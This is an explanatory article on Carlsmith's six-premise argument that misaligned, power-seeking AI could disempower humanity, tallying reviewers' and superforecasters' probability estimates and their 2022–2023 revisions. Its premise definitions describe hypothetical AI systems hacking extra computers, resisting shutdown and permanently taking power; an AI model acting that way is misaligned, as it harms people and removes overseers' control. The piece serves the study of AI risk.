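# How reviewers and forecasters have re-estimated the premises of the power-seeking AI argument, 2021 to 2026

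## What are the six premises, and how do they yield a probability?

The power-seeking argument concerns how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. It runs roughly as follows. People may become able to build AI systems that plan and act more capably than humans do. If such a system has objectives its designers did not want, it will have a reason to gain power, because power helps with almost any objective. If enough such systems succeed, humans could permanently lose control of their future.

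Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell had all made similar arguments before 2021. Joseph Carlsmith (2021) wrote the version that puts a number on each step, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, that April at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. The report was part of the organisation's "Worldview Investigations" project, but Carlsmith described the views as rough, unstable and his own in the forum post that announced it, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. Twelve outside reviewers and a panel of forecasters later gave their own estimates for the same premises.

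### Three terms

Carlsmith's premises concern what he calls APS systems, which combine advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. It does agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has strategic awareness if that model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, plans its moves, but its model covers only the board, so it lacks strategic awareness and isn't an APS system. An APS system doesn't have to match humans at everything. Carlsmith deliberately set the bar below "human-level AI", and he warned that some systems above it might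 not be very threatening.

Misaligned power-seeking is when an AI system gains or keeps power in ways its designers did not intend, because of problems with its objectives. A misaligned system is like an employee who competently steals from the company, rather than one who gives a bad presentation. Not all misaligned behaviour involves seeking power. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, sends electricity to one town and none to its neighbour. That could do a lot of harm, but the system would be using only the control it already has. It would be seeking power if it hacked into extra computers to pursue its plan, or resisted the engineers who came to switch it off.

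A system is practically aligned if it does not engage in misaligned power-seeking on any input it will actually meet. (Carlsmith writes "practically PS-aligned", with PS for power-seeking.) This is a much weaker standard than full alignment, which requires good behaviour on every input that the laws of physics allow. Suppose a company hires a contractor called Bob, who wants money for himself and does not share the company's goals. The company pays him, keeps him away from its bank account and relies on the law to deter theft. Bob might well steal if he could do so safely, but he behaves in the circumstances he meets. If he becomes a skilled hacker, the arrangement may fail without anyone noticing. Practical alignment therefore depends on a system's abilities and surroundings as well as its goals.

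### The premises

All six premises carry the same deadline, 2070. Carlsmith chose the date so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted. In wording close to his, they are:

1. Timelines: it will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
2. Incentives: there will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Alignment Difficulty: it will be much harder to build APS systems that would be practically aligned if deployed than to build ones that would not be, but that are still at least superficially attractive to deploy.
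4. High-Impact Failures: some deployed APS systems will meet inputs on which they seek power in misaligned and high-impact ways, say by causing more than $1 trillion of damage between them.
5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking will grow, in aggregate, until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity.
6. Catastrophe: this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Incentives is one of several premises that are easy to misread. It covers more than demand for APS systems as such. On Carlsmith's usage, if people want tables and flammable wood is the cheapest material, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if every buyer would prefer a fireproof one. Likewise, Incentives could be true because training methods happen to produce planning and strategic awareness, whether or not anybody asked for them.

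Alignment Difficulty is the premise that building a safe system is harder than building an unsafe one that somebody would still want to use. People might use an unsafe system because its faults do not show in testing, or because the profits are large and a competitor is close behind. Someone can think alignment is very hard and still reject the premise if they expect badly aligned systems to be obviously bad, like a house-cleaning robot that kills the cat, so that nobody would want them.

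The trillion-dollar threshold in High-Impact Failures is in 2021 dollars and applies to the total damage from all the systems involved, so no single disaster has to reach it. Carlsmith puts the cost of Hurricane Katrina at about $160 billion, roughly a sixth of the threshold. He also cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Damage can pass the threshold while humans remain firmly in control, which is why Disempowerment is a separate premise.

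### From six figures to one

Each premise after Timelines has a conditional probability, that is, a probability on the assumption that all the earlier premises are true. Suppose a train has a 20% chance of running late, and a passenger whose train is late has a 50% chance of missing a connection. The chance of a late train and a missed connection is 20% × 50%, or 10%. The 50% is not the passenger's overall chance of missing the connection; it applies only on days when the train is late. The same rule extends to six steps:

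P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1–2) × P(4 | 1–3) × P(5 | 1–4) × P(6 | 1–5)

The vertical bar reads "given". With Carlsmith's 2021 figures the multiplication goes like this:

| Premise | Carlsmith's figure | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-Impact Failures | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% |
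| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave Disempowerment a 40% probability on the condition that misaligned systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage. His overall probability that humanity would lose power to AI by this route was 5.4%.

Carlsmith gave different kinds of reasons for his estimates. For Timelines, he relied on forecasting work at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion, and he invited readers to substitute their own number. He gave Incentives 80% because planning and strategic awareness look useful for so many tasks; the remaining 20% mostly reflects the possibility that narrow, specialised systems will do the work instead. He was torn on Alignment Difficulty, expecting full alignment to be very hard but finding practical alignment much more difficult to judge. For High-Impact Failures, he weighed careless or competing developers against the chance that warning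 shots (visible but limited failures) would prompt people to correct the problem. He thought things would be "looking dire" by the stage Disempowerment covers, though the world might still respond effectively. He admitted that he had not thought very much about Catastrophe.

Halving any one of the six figures halves the result, to about 2.6%. Only Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment, both at 40%, can be doubled, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Raising either to 80% gives 10.3%, and raising both gives 20.6%. Raising Timelines to 100% gives only 7.9%. But a low enough figure for any one premise can bring the result close to zero, because the product can never be larger than its smallest factor. Someone who puts Alignment Difficulty at 1% will get a result of 1% or less, whatever they think about the other premises.

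These calculations hold the other five figures fixed, but in practice changing one premise may change the estimate for the next. In an appendix, for example, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, leaving out Incentives. His figure for Alignment Difficulty fell from 40% to 35%, because without strong incentives a flawed system is less likely to look worth deploying. He then gave the remaining steps a combined 20%, and 65% × 35% × 20% again comes to about 5%.

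Carlsmith treated the 5% as a rough estimate. The product ranged from about 1% with optimistic values for every premise to about 40% with pessimistic ones, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. The 5% is also a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, since such a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, a laboratory might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive to do so. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. The estimate excludes catastrophes in which people misuse obedient AI systems. Some critics object that multiplying a long chain of premises biases the answer downwards.

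### Superforecasters and medians

Much of the later evidence comes from superforecasters, people selected for a strong record on short-range forecasting questions. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers that won a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, from 2011 to 2015. According to *Asking Better Questions* (2023), the superforecasters were the top 2% of the project's volunteers, and Tetlock and Mellers put them in teams to improve one another's judgement.

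That record covers only short-range forecasts. Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, reports that the project's forecasts looked between 1 and 549 days ahead. A typical question was whether Serbia would become an official candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. A panel forecasting 2070 from 2023 looks about thirty times as far ahead as the longest of those forecasts, and no one has a track record at that range. Skill at forecasting geopolitics may not carry over to AI, either. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, checked the questions that had come due from its 2022 tournament on existential risk and found that participants, especially superforecasters, had underestimated AI progress.

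Panels usually report a median, the middle answer when all the answers are ranked. If five people answer 1%, 1%, 2%, 30% and 60%, the median is 2%, which doesn't reflect how worried the top two are. Multiplying the median for each premise can also give a different result from taking the median of the forecasters' own products. If one forecaster gives 10% to both of two premises, another gives 10% and 90%, and a third gives 90% and 10%, the median for each premise is 10%, and multiplying the medians yields 1%. But the forecasters' own products are 1%, 9% and 9%, with a median of 9%.

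The real panel shows a similar gap. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith (2023) reports that the superforecasters' median for the overall risk was 1%, while their six premise medians multiply to about 0.2%. The arithmetic of medians may explain part of the difference, and people may also judge the whole risk differently when asked for it directly. Anyone who compares the panel's estimate with Carlsmith's must choose between these two totals, which differ by a factor of five. Definitions can also shift a median. One superforecaster gave separate forecasts for two readings of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith averaged them because together they were distorting the panel's figure.

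### What counts as a revision

The clearest evidence that a person or panel has changed their mind is a re-estimate, meaning a second probability they give for the same claim at a later date. A new figure for one of the six premises shows where the change happened, so it is more informative than a revised overall risk. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to above 10% in May 2022 without giving new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell from the total which premises changed. Doubling the probability of Alignment Difficulty would produce the new total, but so would doubling that of Disempowerment, which reflects a quite different worry, or modestly raising several premises.

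A forecaster may revise their timeline without changing their estimate of the risk. Suppose a forecaster was 95% sure of APS systems by 2070 and expected them around 2050, but now expects them around 2030. Their probability for the Timelines premise can rise by at most five percentage points. They might also conclude that twenty fewer years of safety research make Alignment Difficulty more likely, but that is a separate judgement that readers cannot infer from the new date.

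Similar-sounding questions cause the most confusion. Many surveys ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI able to do most of what humans can do. Those forecasts, and any later revisions to them, are not estimates of Timelines, which concerns APS systems. The superforecasters answered both questions, giving an 80% chance of APS systems by 2070 and a 40% chance of AGI by the same year. Carlsmith points out that the two figures are technically compatible because the thresholds differ, but he leaves open whether the difference justifies so wide a gap.

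## What did the first outside reviewers estimate?

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review Carlsmith's draft. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith 2021), posted that December, gives their answers and a table of their probabilities and main objections. Twelve reviews are now public. Another reviewer, an academic economist who works on AI, declined to publish theirs.

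Four of the twelve reviewers are philosophers: Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace. Daniel Kokotajlo and Neel Nanda are AI safety researchers, Ben Garfinkel studies AI governance, and Eli Lifland is a forecaster. Nate Soares led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also worked. Leopold Aschenbrenner had written on economic growth and called himself "less steeped in the AI debate". Anonymous 1 is a software engineer on an AI research team, and Anonymous 2 is an academic computer scientist.

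Ten of the reviews date from 2021. Aschenbrenner's is dated 10 August and gives his views from about July. Carlsmith added Lifland's review in October 2022 and Levinstein's in July 2023. Levinstein is the only reviewer who could have taken ChatGPT into account, since it was released in November 2022, but he may have written his review before ChatGPT came out and Carlsmith posted it later.

Soares wrote free-form comments, but most reviewers answered a questionnaire. It summarised Carlsmith's case for each premise and asked reviewers whether they found it persuasive and what rough probability they would give. A footnote explained these probabilities in terms of bets. Someone who puts an event below 10% would rather win $10,000 if a ten-sided die comes up 1 than if the event happens.

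The reviewers had read Carlsmith's figures before they gave theirs, which probably moved some of their estimates towards his. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, accepted three of his six figures. The reviewers were also not a random sample of experts, and Garfinkel had already discussed earlier drafts with Carlsmith. The reviews are therefore more useful for their range of reasons than as a poll.

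### Twelve sets of figures

The table runs from the lowest overall estimate to the highest.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment Difficulty | High-Impact Failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous 2 | >99% (?) | 50% | none given | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% (?) | <0.001% |
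| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
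| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Soares | 85% | 100%† | 90%† | 95%† | 95%† | 100%† | >77% |
| **Median** | 70% | 80% | 65% | 72.5% | 57% | 90% | 2.75% |
| **Range** | 10% to >99% | 20% to 100% | 0.1% to 90% | 10% to 95% | 0.5% or less to 95% | <0.1% to 100% | 0.00002% to >77% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |

The question marks indicate Carlsmith's doubts about two of Anonymous 2's answers. The Timelines answer may have been above 0.99%, rather than above 99%. The Catastrophe premise is about how bad permanent disempowerment would be if it happened, but Anonymous 2 may have read it as being about whether disempowerment will happen. Someone who read it that way could easily give a tiny number. Without that answer, the range for Catastrophe starts at 50%.

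The figures in Soares's row are only roughly comparable with the others, because he had in mind his own broader category of dangerous AI rather than APS systems. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares (2021) worked mainly from the three-premise version in Carlsmith's appendix. He gave 85% to Timelines, 95% to a version of Alignment Difficulty that assumes only Timelines, and 95% to the claim that deployed misaligned systems would then cause an existential catastrophe. These multiply to 77%, which he thought was too low. He picked the figures marked with a dagger off the cuff for the six-premise version, and they multiply to about 69%. Without them, the median falls to 57.5% for Alignment Difficulty, 65% for High-Impact Failures, 50% for Disempowerment and 85% for Catastrophe.

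Most reviewers' overall estimates are close to the product of their probabilities for the six premises. The clearest exception is Kokotajlo, who put the overall risk at 65% although his probabilities multiply to about 44%. Like Soares, he worried that long chains of premises produce estimates that are too low.

The medians in the table multiply to about 13.5%, about five times the median overall estimate of 2.75%. The two figures differ because the reviewers doubted different premises. Wallace is the most sceptical about Timelines but gives High-Impact Failures 95%, while Anonymous 1 is confident about Timelines and gives High-Impact Failures only 10%. Both reach an overall estimate of 2%, but neither low figure changes the median for its premise much.

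Thorstad's estimate is so small because of two premises, Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment. Replacing his figures for these with Carlsmith's 40% for each, and keeping his other four, would raise his estimate from 0.00002% to about 0.7%.

### Why Aschenbrenner and Lifland differ sixtyfold

Aschenbrenner's 0.5% and Lifland's 30% are a more typical case, because neither man gave an extreme answer to any premise. Dividing Lifland's figure for each premise by Aschenbrenner's shows how much that premise adds to the gap:

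| Premise | Aschenbrenner | Lifland | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 25% | 65% | 2.6 |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 1.1 |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 75% | 1.9 |
| High-Impact Failures | 65% | 90% | 1.4 |
| Disempowerment | 20% | 80% | 4.0 |
| Catastrophe | 50% | 95% | 1.9 |
| Product | 0.52% | 30% | 58 |

The ratios multiply, so several modest disagreements produce a very large one. Disempowerment contributes the most. Disempowerment and Catastrophe together account for a factor of 7.6, and the first four premises together account for another factor of 7.6.

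Aschenbrenner and Lifland also disagree about when APS systems will arrive, but that explains much less of the gap between their estimates. Aschenbrenner calculated that his estimate would rise to about 1.3% if he used 65% for Timelines, as Carlsmith and Lifland do. Lifland's estimate would still be more than twenty times as high.

### Timelines and Incentives

Aschenbrenner gave Timelines only 25% because he expected APS systems to come well after other very capable AI. He thought the long-range planning involved in strategic awareness would be much harder to build than a human-level language model. If so, people would have years of experience with safer systems and could use those systems to help make the dangerous ones safe. Carlsmith agreed that a human-level language model would not necessarily plan that well, but said he was already forecasting something more advanced.

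Garfinkel gave no separate argument for his 30%, but he questioned what should count as a single AI system. In his questionnaire answers (*Alignment report reviewer questions*), Garfinkel (2021) pointed out that thousands of people develop the International Space Station together, using many pieces of software, and he expected AI systems to divide up such work too. He suggested that the definition of an APS system might exclude a loose network of thousands of models. If so, AI could automate much of science without making Timelines true. Carlsmith thought the point was useful, but didn't want people to conclude that a modular system would have none of the problems he described.

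At the other end of the range, Soares argued that sceptics could no longer name specific obstacles to artificial general intelligence. Fifteen years earlier, people had called it distant because computers could not recognise images, play Go or do simple programming, but by 2021 computers could do nearly all of that. He did not know of a project that was about to succeed, but he wouldn't have been shocked to hear of one.

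Carlsmith doubted that anyone understood AI well enough to recognise the remaining obstacles. He compared the problem to emulating a human brain, where fifty years of impressive neuroscience may have completed less than half the work. For Soares, the disagreement affects more than the first premise, because he would have given humanity much better odds if general AI came after 2070.

Reviewers disagreed less about incentives, and four gave exactly Carlsmith's 80%, though not all for the same reasons. Aschenbrenner stressed that planning is useful. He suspected that AI would need it to produce explosive economic growth, because a system that only answers questions would still depend on human workers. Garfinkel denied that planners are inherently more useful. He argued that, with enough experience, a version of AlphaGo that could not plan would play as well as the real one. He still gave 80%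 because real-world experience is scarce, which makes planning by far the more efficient way to get good results. Carlsmith replied that experience could not substitute for planning in some tasks, such as landing on a new planet and building a car from whatever materials are there.

Thorstad's 20% is the lowest estimate for Incentives. According to Carlsmith's summary, Thorstad wanted more clarity about what agentic planning is and how much of the world a strategically aware system has to model. The stricter these requirements are, the easier it is to imagine useful AI that doesn't meet them. Anonymous 1, who estimated 50%, thought demand for machine learning might slow down.

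### High-Impact Failures

Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's 65% for High-Impact Failures, reasoning that a committed terrorist group could already do a great deal of damage without powerful AI. Tarsney estimated 40%. Anonymous 1 gave the premise 10%, expecting smaller failures to teach people how to prevent the large ones. This reviewer also objected to the comparison with climate change, because far more people can emit carbon than will be able to build APS systems.

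Garfinkel found the premise ambiguous. A trillion dollars of damage could mean a financial crash, a pandemic, a war or a policy that slows growth, and some of these would be much more alarming signs of what was to come than others. He would have preferred to skip the premise and estimate permanent disempowerment directly. Carlsmith conceded the ambiguity and added that AI systems might outgrow human institutions without damaging anything, for instance by running a successful economy of their own and expanding into space first.

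Soares also objected to the threshold because he thought few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone. He thought abilities might improve so fast that developers would pass through this range in a weekend. His argument hardly affects the estimate for High-Impact Failures, because killing everyone would also count, but it greatly raises the estimate for Disempowerment once the threshold has been crossed. Carlsmith was sympathetic and wrote that he had been thinking about revising his figure for Disempowerment to reflect the connection between the two premises.

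### Would people regain control?

The reviewers' estimates for disempowerment run from 0.5% or less to 95%, one of the widest ranges in the table. They disagreed about whether people could still stop misaligned AI systems that had already done serious harm.

Aschenbrenner thought people could probably contain misaligned AI. He saw it as one more dangerous agent in a world that already has many. China, in his view, is misaligned, heavily armed and probably power-seeking, but other powers keep it in check. A rogue AI system would likewise face rival AI systems, specialised cyber-defences, and governments that could bomb its data centres or intercept shipments of chips. He expected governments to act because he thought societies were far too cautious about new technology. For example, officials had suspended a Covid vaccine over extremely rare side effects while the virus was spreading. He could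 see AI systems winning only if one of them improved very suddenly, or if many of them deceived people in the same way for years.

Carlsmith replied that people could lose power even if no single AI system took over. He pointed out that human groups hold one another in check, but this has not helped chimpanzees. He imagined a world of evenly matched AI systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website, in which humans could not compete with any of them.

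So Carlsmith's question was whether humans and the AI systems they controlled would remain competitive. If nobody could build aligned APS systems, he thought cyber-defence and control over chips would be a temporary fix at best. The systems would not have to conspire, because if nobody knew how to align an APS system, every one built would be misaligned.

The reply shows that competition among AI systems would not by itself protect people. It is a weaker answer to Aschenbrenner's claim that governments would react early and forcefully. Carlsmith accepted that people's wariness of new technology would help, but he pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them, as a case where the world had not been cautious.

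Lifland, by contrast, thought that each additional developer makes humanity's safety harder to achieve, because the world has to reach a state in which nobody deploys an AI system that could disempower everyone. He thought people tend to miss this when they ask whether a particular AI system will take over, and he gave the premise 80%. Levinstein gave it 50% and wanted more attention to the balance of power between aligned and misaligned AI systems, and to the possibility that people would hand over power voluntarily.

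A related dispute was whether people would learn from warning shots. Kokotajlo thought much of the optimism about AI depended on them, and saw many ways suitable ones might never come. Soares expected people to waste any that did. He called Covid-19 a ten-trillion-dollar warning shot about pandemics and predicted that it would not even lead to a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research. He thought a ban on dangerous AI research would be harder still, because companies stand to make enormous profits from AI.

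Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but he pointed out that much smaller disasters, at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, had turned many people against nuclear power. If an AI system crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people with a bioweapon before anyone stopped it, he could imagine research bans, and even threats to bomb countries that built large computing clusters. Soares granted that an event like this might be enough, but considered it very unlikely, because the AI system would have to be in the narrow range between harmless and unstoppable. Carlsmith had used a version of the same argument against Aschenbrenner, who hoped a frightening failure would lead to a moratorium.

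Some of the variation may come from the wording. Garfinkel was unsure what "disempowerment" covered, apart from extreme cases such as everyone being killed. He asked whether it would happen in a single disaster or gradually over many years, which would affect how easily people could reverse it. Carlsmith put most weight on two scenarios. In one, a subset of AI systems gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. In the other, misaligned systems around the world gain power in many separate ways over a short period, perhaps less than five years. He was more hopeful about slower changes, because people would have time to notice them.

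### Would disempowerment be a catastrophe?

Most reviewers gave Catastrophe a high probability. Aschenbrenner's 50% was the lowest apart from Anonymous 2's doubtful answer. He gave two reasons. First, people would fight hardest against the AI systems with the worst goals, so the ones that did take over would probably be only slightly misaligned. A system that maximised national income, properly understood, might neglect opera but otherwise do quite well. He compared this outcome to living under a political party one dislikes. Second, evolution is crude but still produced creatures with a sophisticated morality, so training might do the same for AI.

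Aschenbrenner may have counted the first reason twice. He wrote that his 20% for Disempowerment already covered mostly catastrophic cases. If it did, the milder outcomes should not also lower his figure for Catastrophe, so his overall estimate is somewhat too low by his own reasoning.

Carlsmith rejected both arguments. He thought that in most cases where humans lost power, they would have tried and failed to keep it, so the AI systems that won would not be ones people found tolerable. He also expected national income to stop tracking human welfare if a powerful system pushed income as high as it could. As for morality, he saw no reason why training a system to maximise clicks should give it human values, however intelligent it became.

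Garfinkel and Tarsney raised the possibility that humans ought to give up some power. Tarsney, who estimated 80%, thought that in some of these scenarios people should have given the AI systems power but had not. Garfinkel, who estimated 75%, suggested that humans might otherwise enslave AI systems or create ones that suffer. He also imagined an AI system that ruled as a benevolent dictator and shared most human values but refused to give up control. Carlsmith answered that he would not call people disempowered if they could still direct large amounts of resources as they wished.

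## Which premises did the superforecaster panel revise most between 2022 and 2023?

The twelve reviewers each gave one set of figures, but a panel of superforecasters estimated the same six premises twice, in September 2022 and May 2023. The panel's median for Disempowerment fell from 13.5% to 5%, the largest proportional change. Its median for Catastrophe fell from 76.5% to 40%, the largest change in percentage points. The panel became more confident about Timelines, Incentives and Alignment Difficulty.

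The panel's members worked alone the first time and as a team afterwards, and twelve more people joined. A shift in a median therefore doesn't show how many people changed their minds.

### How the project worked

Good Judgment, a forecasting company that grew out of Tetlock and Mellers's project, ran the panel. The idea came from the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund was deciding how to spend hundreds of millions of dollars, and its staff thought their beliefs about AI needed more outside scrutiny. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner et al., September 2022) offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed those beliefs. The fund also wanted superforecasters to check its prize decisions, as "a lay jury of smart, calibrated, impartial people".

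After FTX filed for bankruptcy that November, Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, took over the cost of the panel under a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment. The same organisation paid for both the report and the superforecasters' review of it. If that put any pressure on the forecasters, they still estimated the overall risk to be much lower than Carlsmith did.

In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten self-described AI experts and eleven generalists, completed a survey on their own. The survey closely followed the reviewers' questionnaire, which described its claims as "imprecisely operationalized", so the task was unusual for people known for forecasting questions with clear right answers. The superforecasters also answered a new question about the multiple-stage fallacy, namely whether multiplying their six probabilities gave a significantly different result from estimating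 the overall risk directly. Seventeen agreed to publish their reviews, and the four who declined were all AI experts.

Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the superforecasters could work as a team, challenge one another and update their forecasts. Twelve more superforecasters added their own forecasts. The discussion began in autumn 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and GPT-4 the following March. In May 2023 Good Judgment reopened the questions for a final round, then took the median across each person's last forecast.

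Carlsmith averaged one forecaster's two readings of "strategic awareness" and made one other change to the September data, which he explains in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. A generalist's entries of 0.01% did not match the written review, so he replaced them with phrases such as "Less than .5%", which the spreadsheet leaves out of the medians. Counting them as low numbers would lower the September median for Disempowerment from 13.5% to 12% and the one for Catastrophe from 76.5% to 75%, too little to affect the comparison with May.

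### The two sets of medians

The ratio in the last column is the May figure divided by the September one.

| Premise | September 2022 | May 2023 | Change in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 67.5% | 80% | +12.5 | 1.19 |
| Incentives | 85% | 90% | +5 | 1.06 |
| Alignment Difficulty | 50% | 58% | +8 | 1.16 |
| High-Impact Failures | 30% | 25% | −5 | 0.83 |
| Disempowerment | 13.5% | 5% | −8.5 | 0.37 |
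| Catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% | −36.5 | 0.52 |
| Product of the six medians | 0.89% | 0.21% | −0.68 | 0.23 |
| Stated overall risk | 0.3% | 1% | +0.7 | about 4 |

(The stated risk in September was 0.25% before rounding, which is why the ratio is about 4.)

Because the premises' probabilities are multiplied together, the ratio shows how much each change affects the product. The median for Disempowerment fell by only 8.5 points, but that alone cuts the product by almost two thirds. The fall of 36.5 points for Catastrophe cuts it by a little under half. The change for Catastrophe is still the most striking in the table, because the median crossed 50%. Between September and May, the median forecaster went from thinking that permanent disempowerment would probably be an existential catastrophe to thinking that it probably would not.

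The estimate for Timelines rose the most, from a 67.5% to an 80% chance that someone will be able to build APS systems by 2070. The estimate for Alignment Difficulty rose less. Its September median was 50%, but forecasters disagreed widely, and the AI experts tended to give higher figures than the generalists.

When the medians are multiplied one premise at a time, the product up to and including Alignment Difficulty rose from 29% in September to 42% in May. With High-Impact Failures included, it rose from 8.6% to 10.4%, so on these figures a trillion-dollar disaster caused by misaligned AI looked slightly more likely. The product fell only once Disempowerment was included, from 1.2% to 0.5%. Judging by its medians, the panel became more pessimistic about whether AI systems would do serious damage, but much more optimistic about what would happen afterwards.

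### Why did the product fall while the stated risk rose?

The product of the medians fell to about a quarter of its September value, while the overall risk that the forecasters stated rose about fourfold. This looks contradictory, but it isn't, because the median forecaster on one premise is usually not the median forecaster on the next. Some of the individual answers from September show how this works:

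| Forecaster | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment Difficulty | High-Impact Failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Own product | Stated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI expert 1 | 80% | 90% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.00001% | 0.000009% |
| AI expert 8 | 35% | 100% | 100% | 0.001% | 1% | 50% | 0.000002% | 0.000002% |
| AI expert 9 | 90% | 80% | 95% | 40% | 15% | 10% | 0.4% | 15% |
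| Generalist 2 | 5% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 40% | 95% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Generalist 3 | 60% | 70% | 5% | 60% | 1% | 95% | 0.01% | "Less than 1%" |
| Generalist 6 | 85% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 20% | 99% | 16% | 12% |
| Generalist 11 | 35% | 85% | 20% | 50% | 10% | 99% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Generalist 2 doubted Timelines, generalist 3 doubted Alignment Difficulty, and expert 8 thought High-Impact Failures almost impossible. Low answers like these hardly affected the medians, so multiplying the September medians overstated the typical forecaster's estimate of the risk. Multiplying each forecaster's own answers and then taking the median gave about 0.14%, while multiplying the medians gave 0.89%, about six times as high.

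By May the gap ran the other way, with the product of the medians at about a fifth of the stated risk. A simplified case with two premises and three forecasters shows how such a reversal can happen:

| Forecaster | First answers | Own product | Later answers | Own product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10% and 90% | 9% | 20% and 90% | 18% |
| Ben | 90% and 10% | 9% | 90% and 20% | 18% |
| Cara | 90% and 90% | 81% | 20% and 20% | 4% |
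| Median | 90% and 90% | 9% | 20% and 20% | 18% |

Two of the three people, Ann and Ben, became more worried, so the median overall risk doubled from 9% to 18%. But Cara became much less worried, and her new answers lowered the median for each premise from 90% to 20%. The product of the medians therefore fell from 81% to 4%.

Some forecasters also stated an overall risk that did not match the product of their premises. Expert 9 gave 15% when the premises multiply to 0.4%, and Expert 4 gave 5% when they multiply to 0.007%. One generalist answered "20% or around 0%". Such large mismatches were rare in September. Of the 18 people who stated a single number, twelve gave roughly their own product and five gave something higher. If, after the team discussion, more people estimated the overall risk directly instead of multiplying their premises, the stated median could have risen even as their answers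 on the later premises fell. The survey had already prompted the original 21 to compare the two methods.

Rounding could also explain part of the rise. All the May medians are whole percentages, including those for the AGI questions. If the platform accepted only whole percentages, someone who had written 0.3% in September would have had to choose between 0% and 1%. Fifteen of the 21 had put the overall risk below 1%, so rounding up could have moved the median to 1% without new arguments or evidence.

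Good Judgment's table has no individual forecasts for May, so it doesn't show how much each of these explanations contributed. The 1% better summarizes the panel's view of the overall risk, because the forecasters estimated that risk directly. The 0.2% is the product of six separate medians, and perhaps no one on the panel believed it.

### Did language models change the forecasts?

ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both released between the two sets of figures and may have contributed to the changes. This explanation is most plausible for Timelines, since a forecaster who had doubted that anyone would build APS systems by 2070 could reasonably have doubted it less after using GPT-4.

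Better chatbots are a much less plausible explanation for the revision to Catastrophe, which Carlsmith regards as largely a question of philosophy and ethics. They provide little evidence for or against that premise. Discussion among the forecasters, or the arrival of new ones, probably explains more of the fall from 76.5% to 40%.

The team discussion began around the time ChatGPT came out, but discussion alone could have changed many answers. The forecasters had interpreted a long, abstract report on their own, and some had probably read a premise differently from their colleagues. Talking it over would have exposed those differences and introduced people to objections they had not considered.

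New members could have moved the medians even if nobody changed their mind. In September, eleven people put Catastrophe at 75% or higher, eight at 20% or lower, and two at 50%. Because so few answers fell between the high and low groups, adding two sceptics to the original 21 people would have lowered the median from about 75% to 50%.

For Disempowerment, nine of the original 21 forecasters were already at 5% or below. If all 33 people eventually answered, the original members kept their September figures, and eight of the twelve newcomers also said 5% or less, the median would have been exactly 5%. The newcomers would have had to be fairly sceptical, and nothing shows that they were, but the whole fall could have happened without any of the original forecasters revising their estimates.

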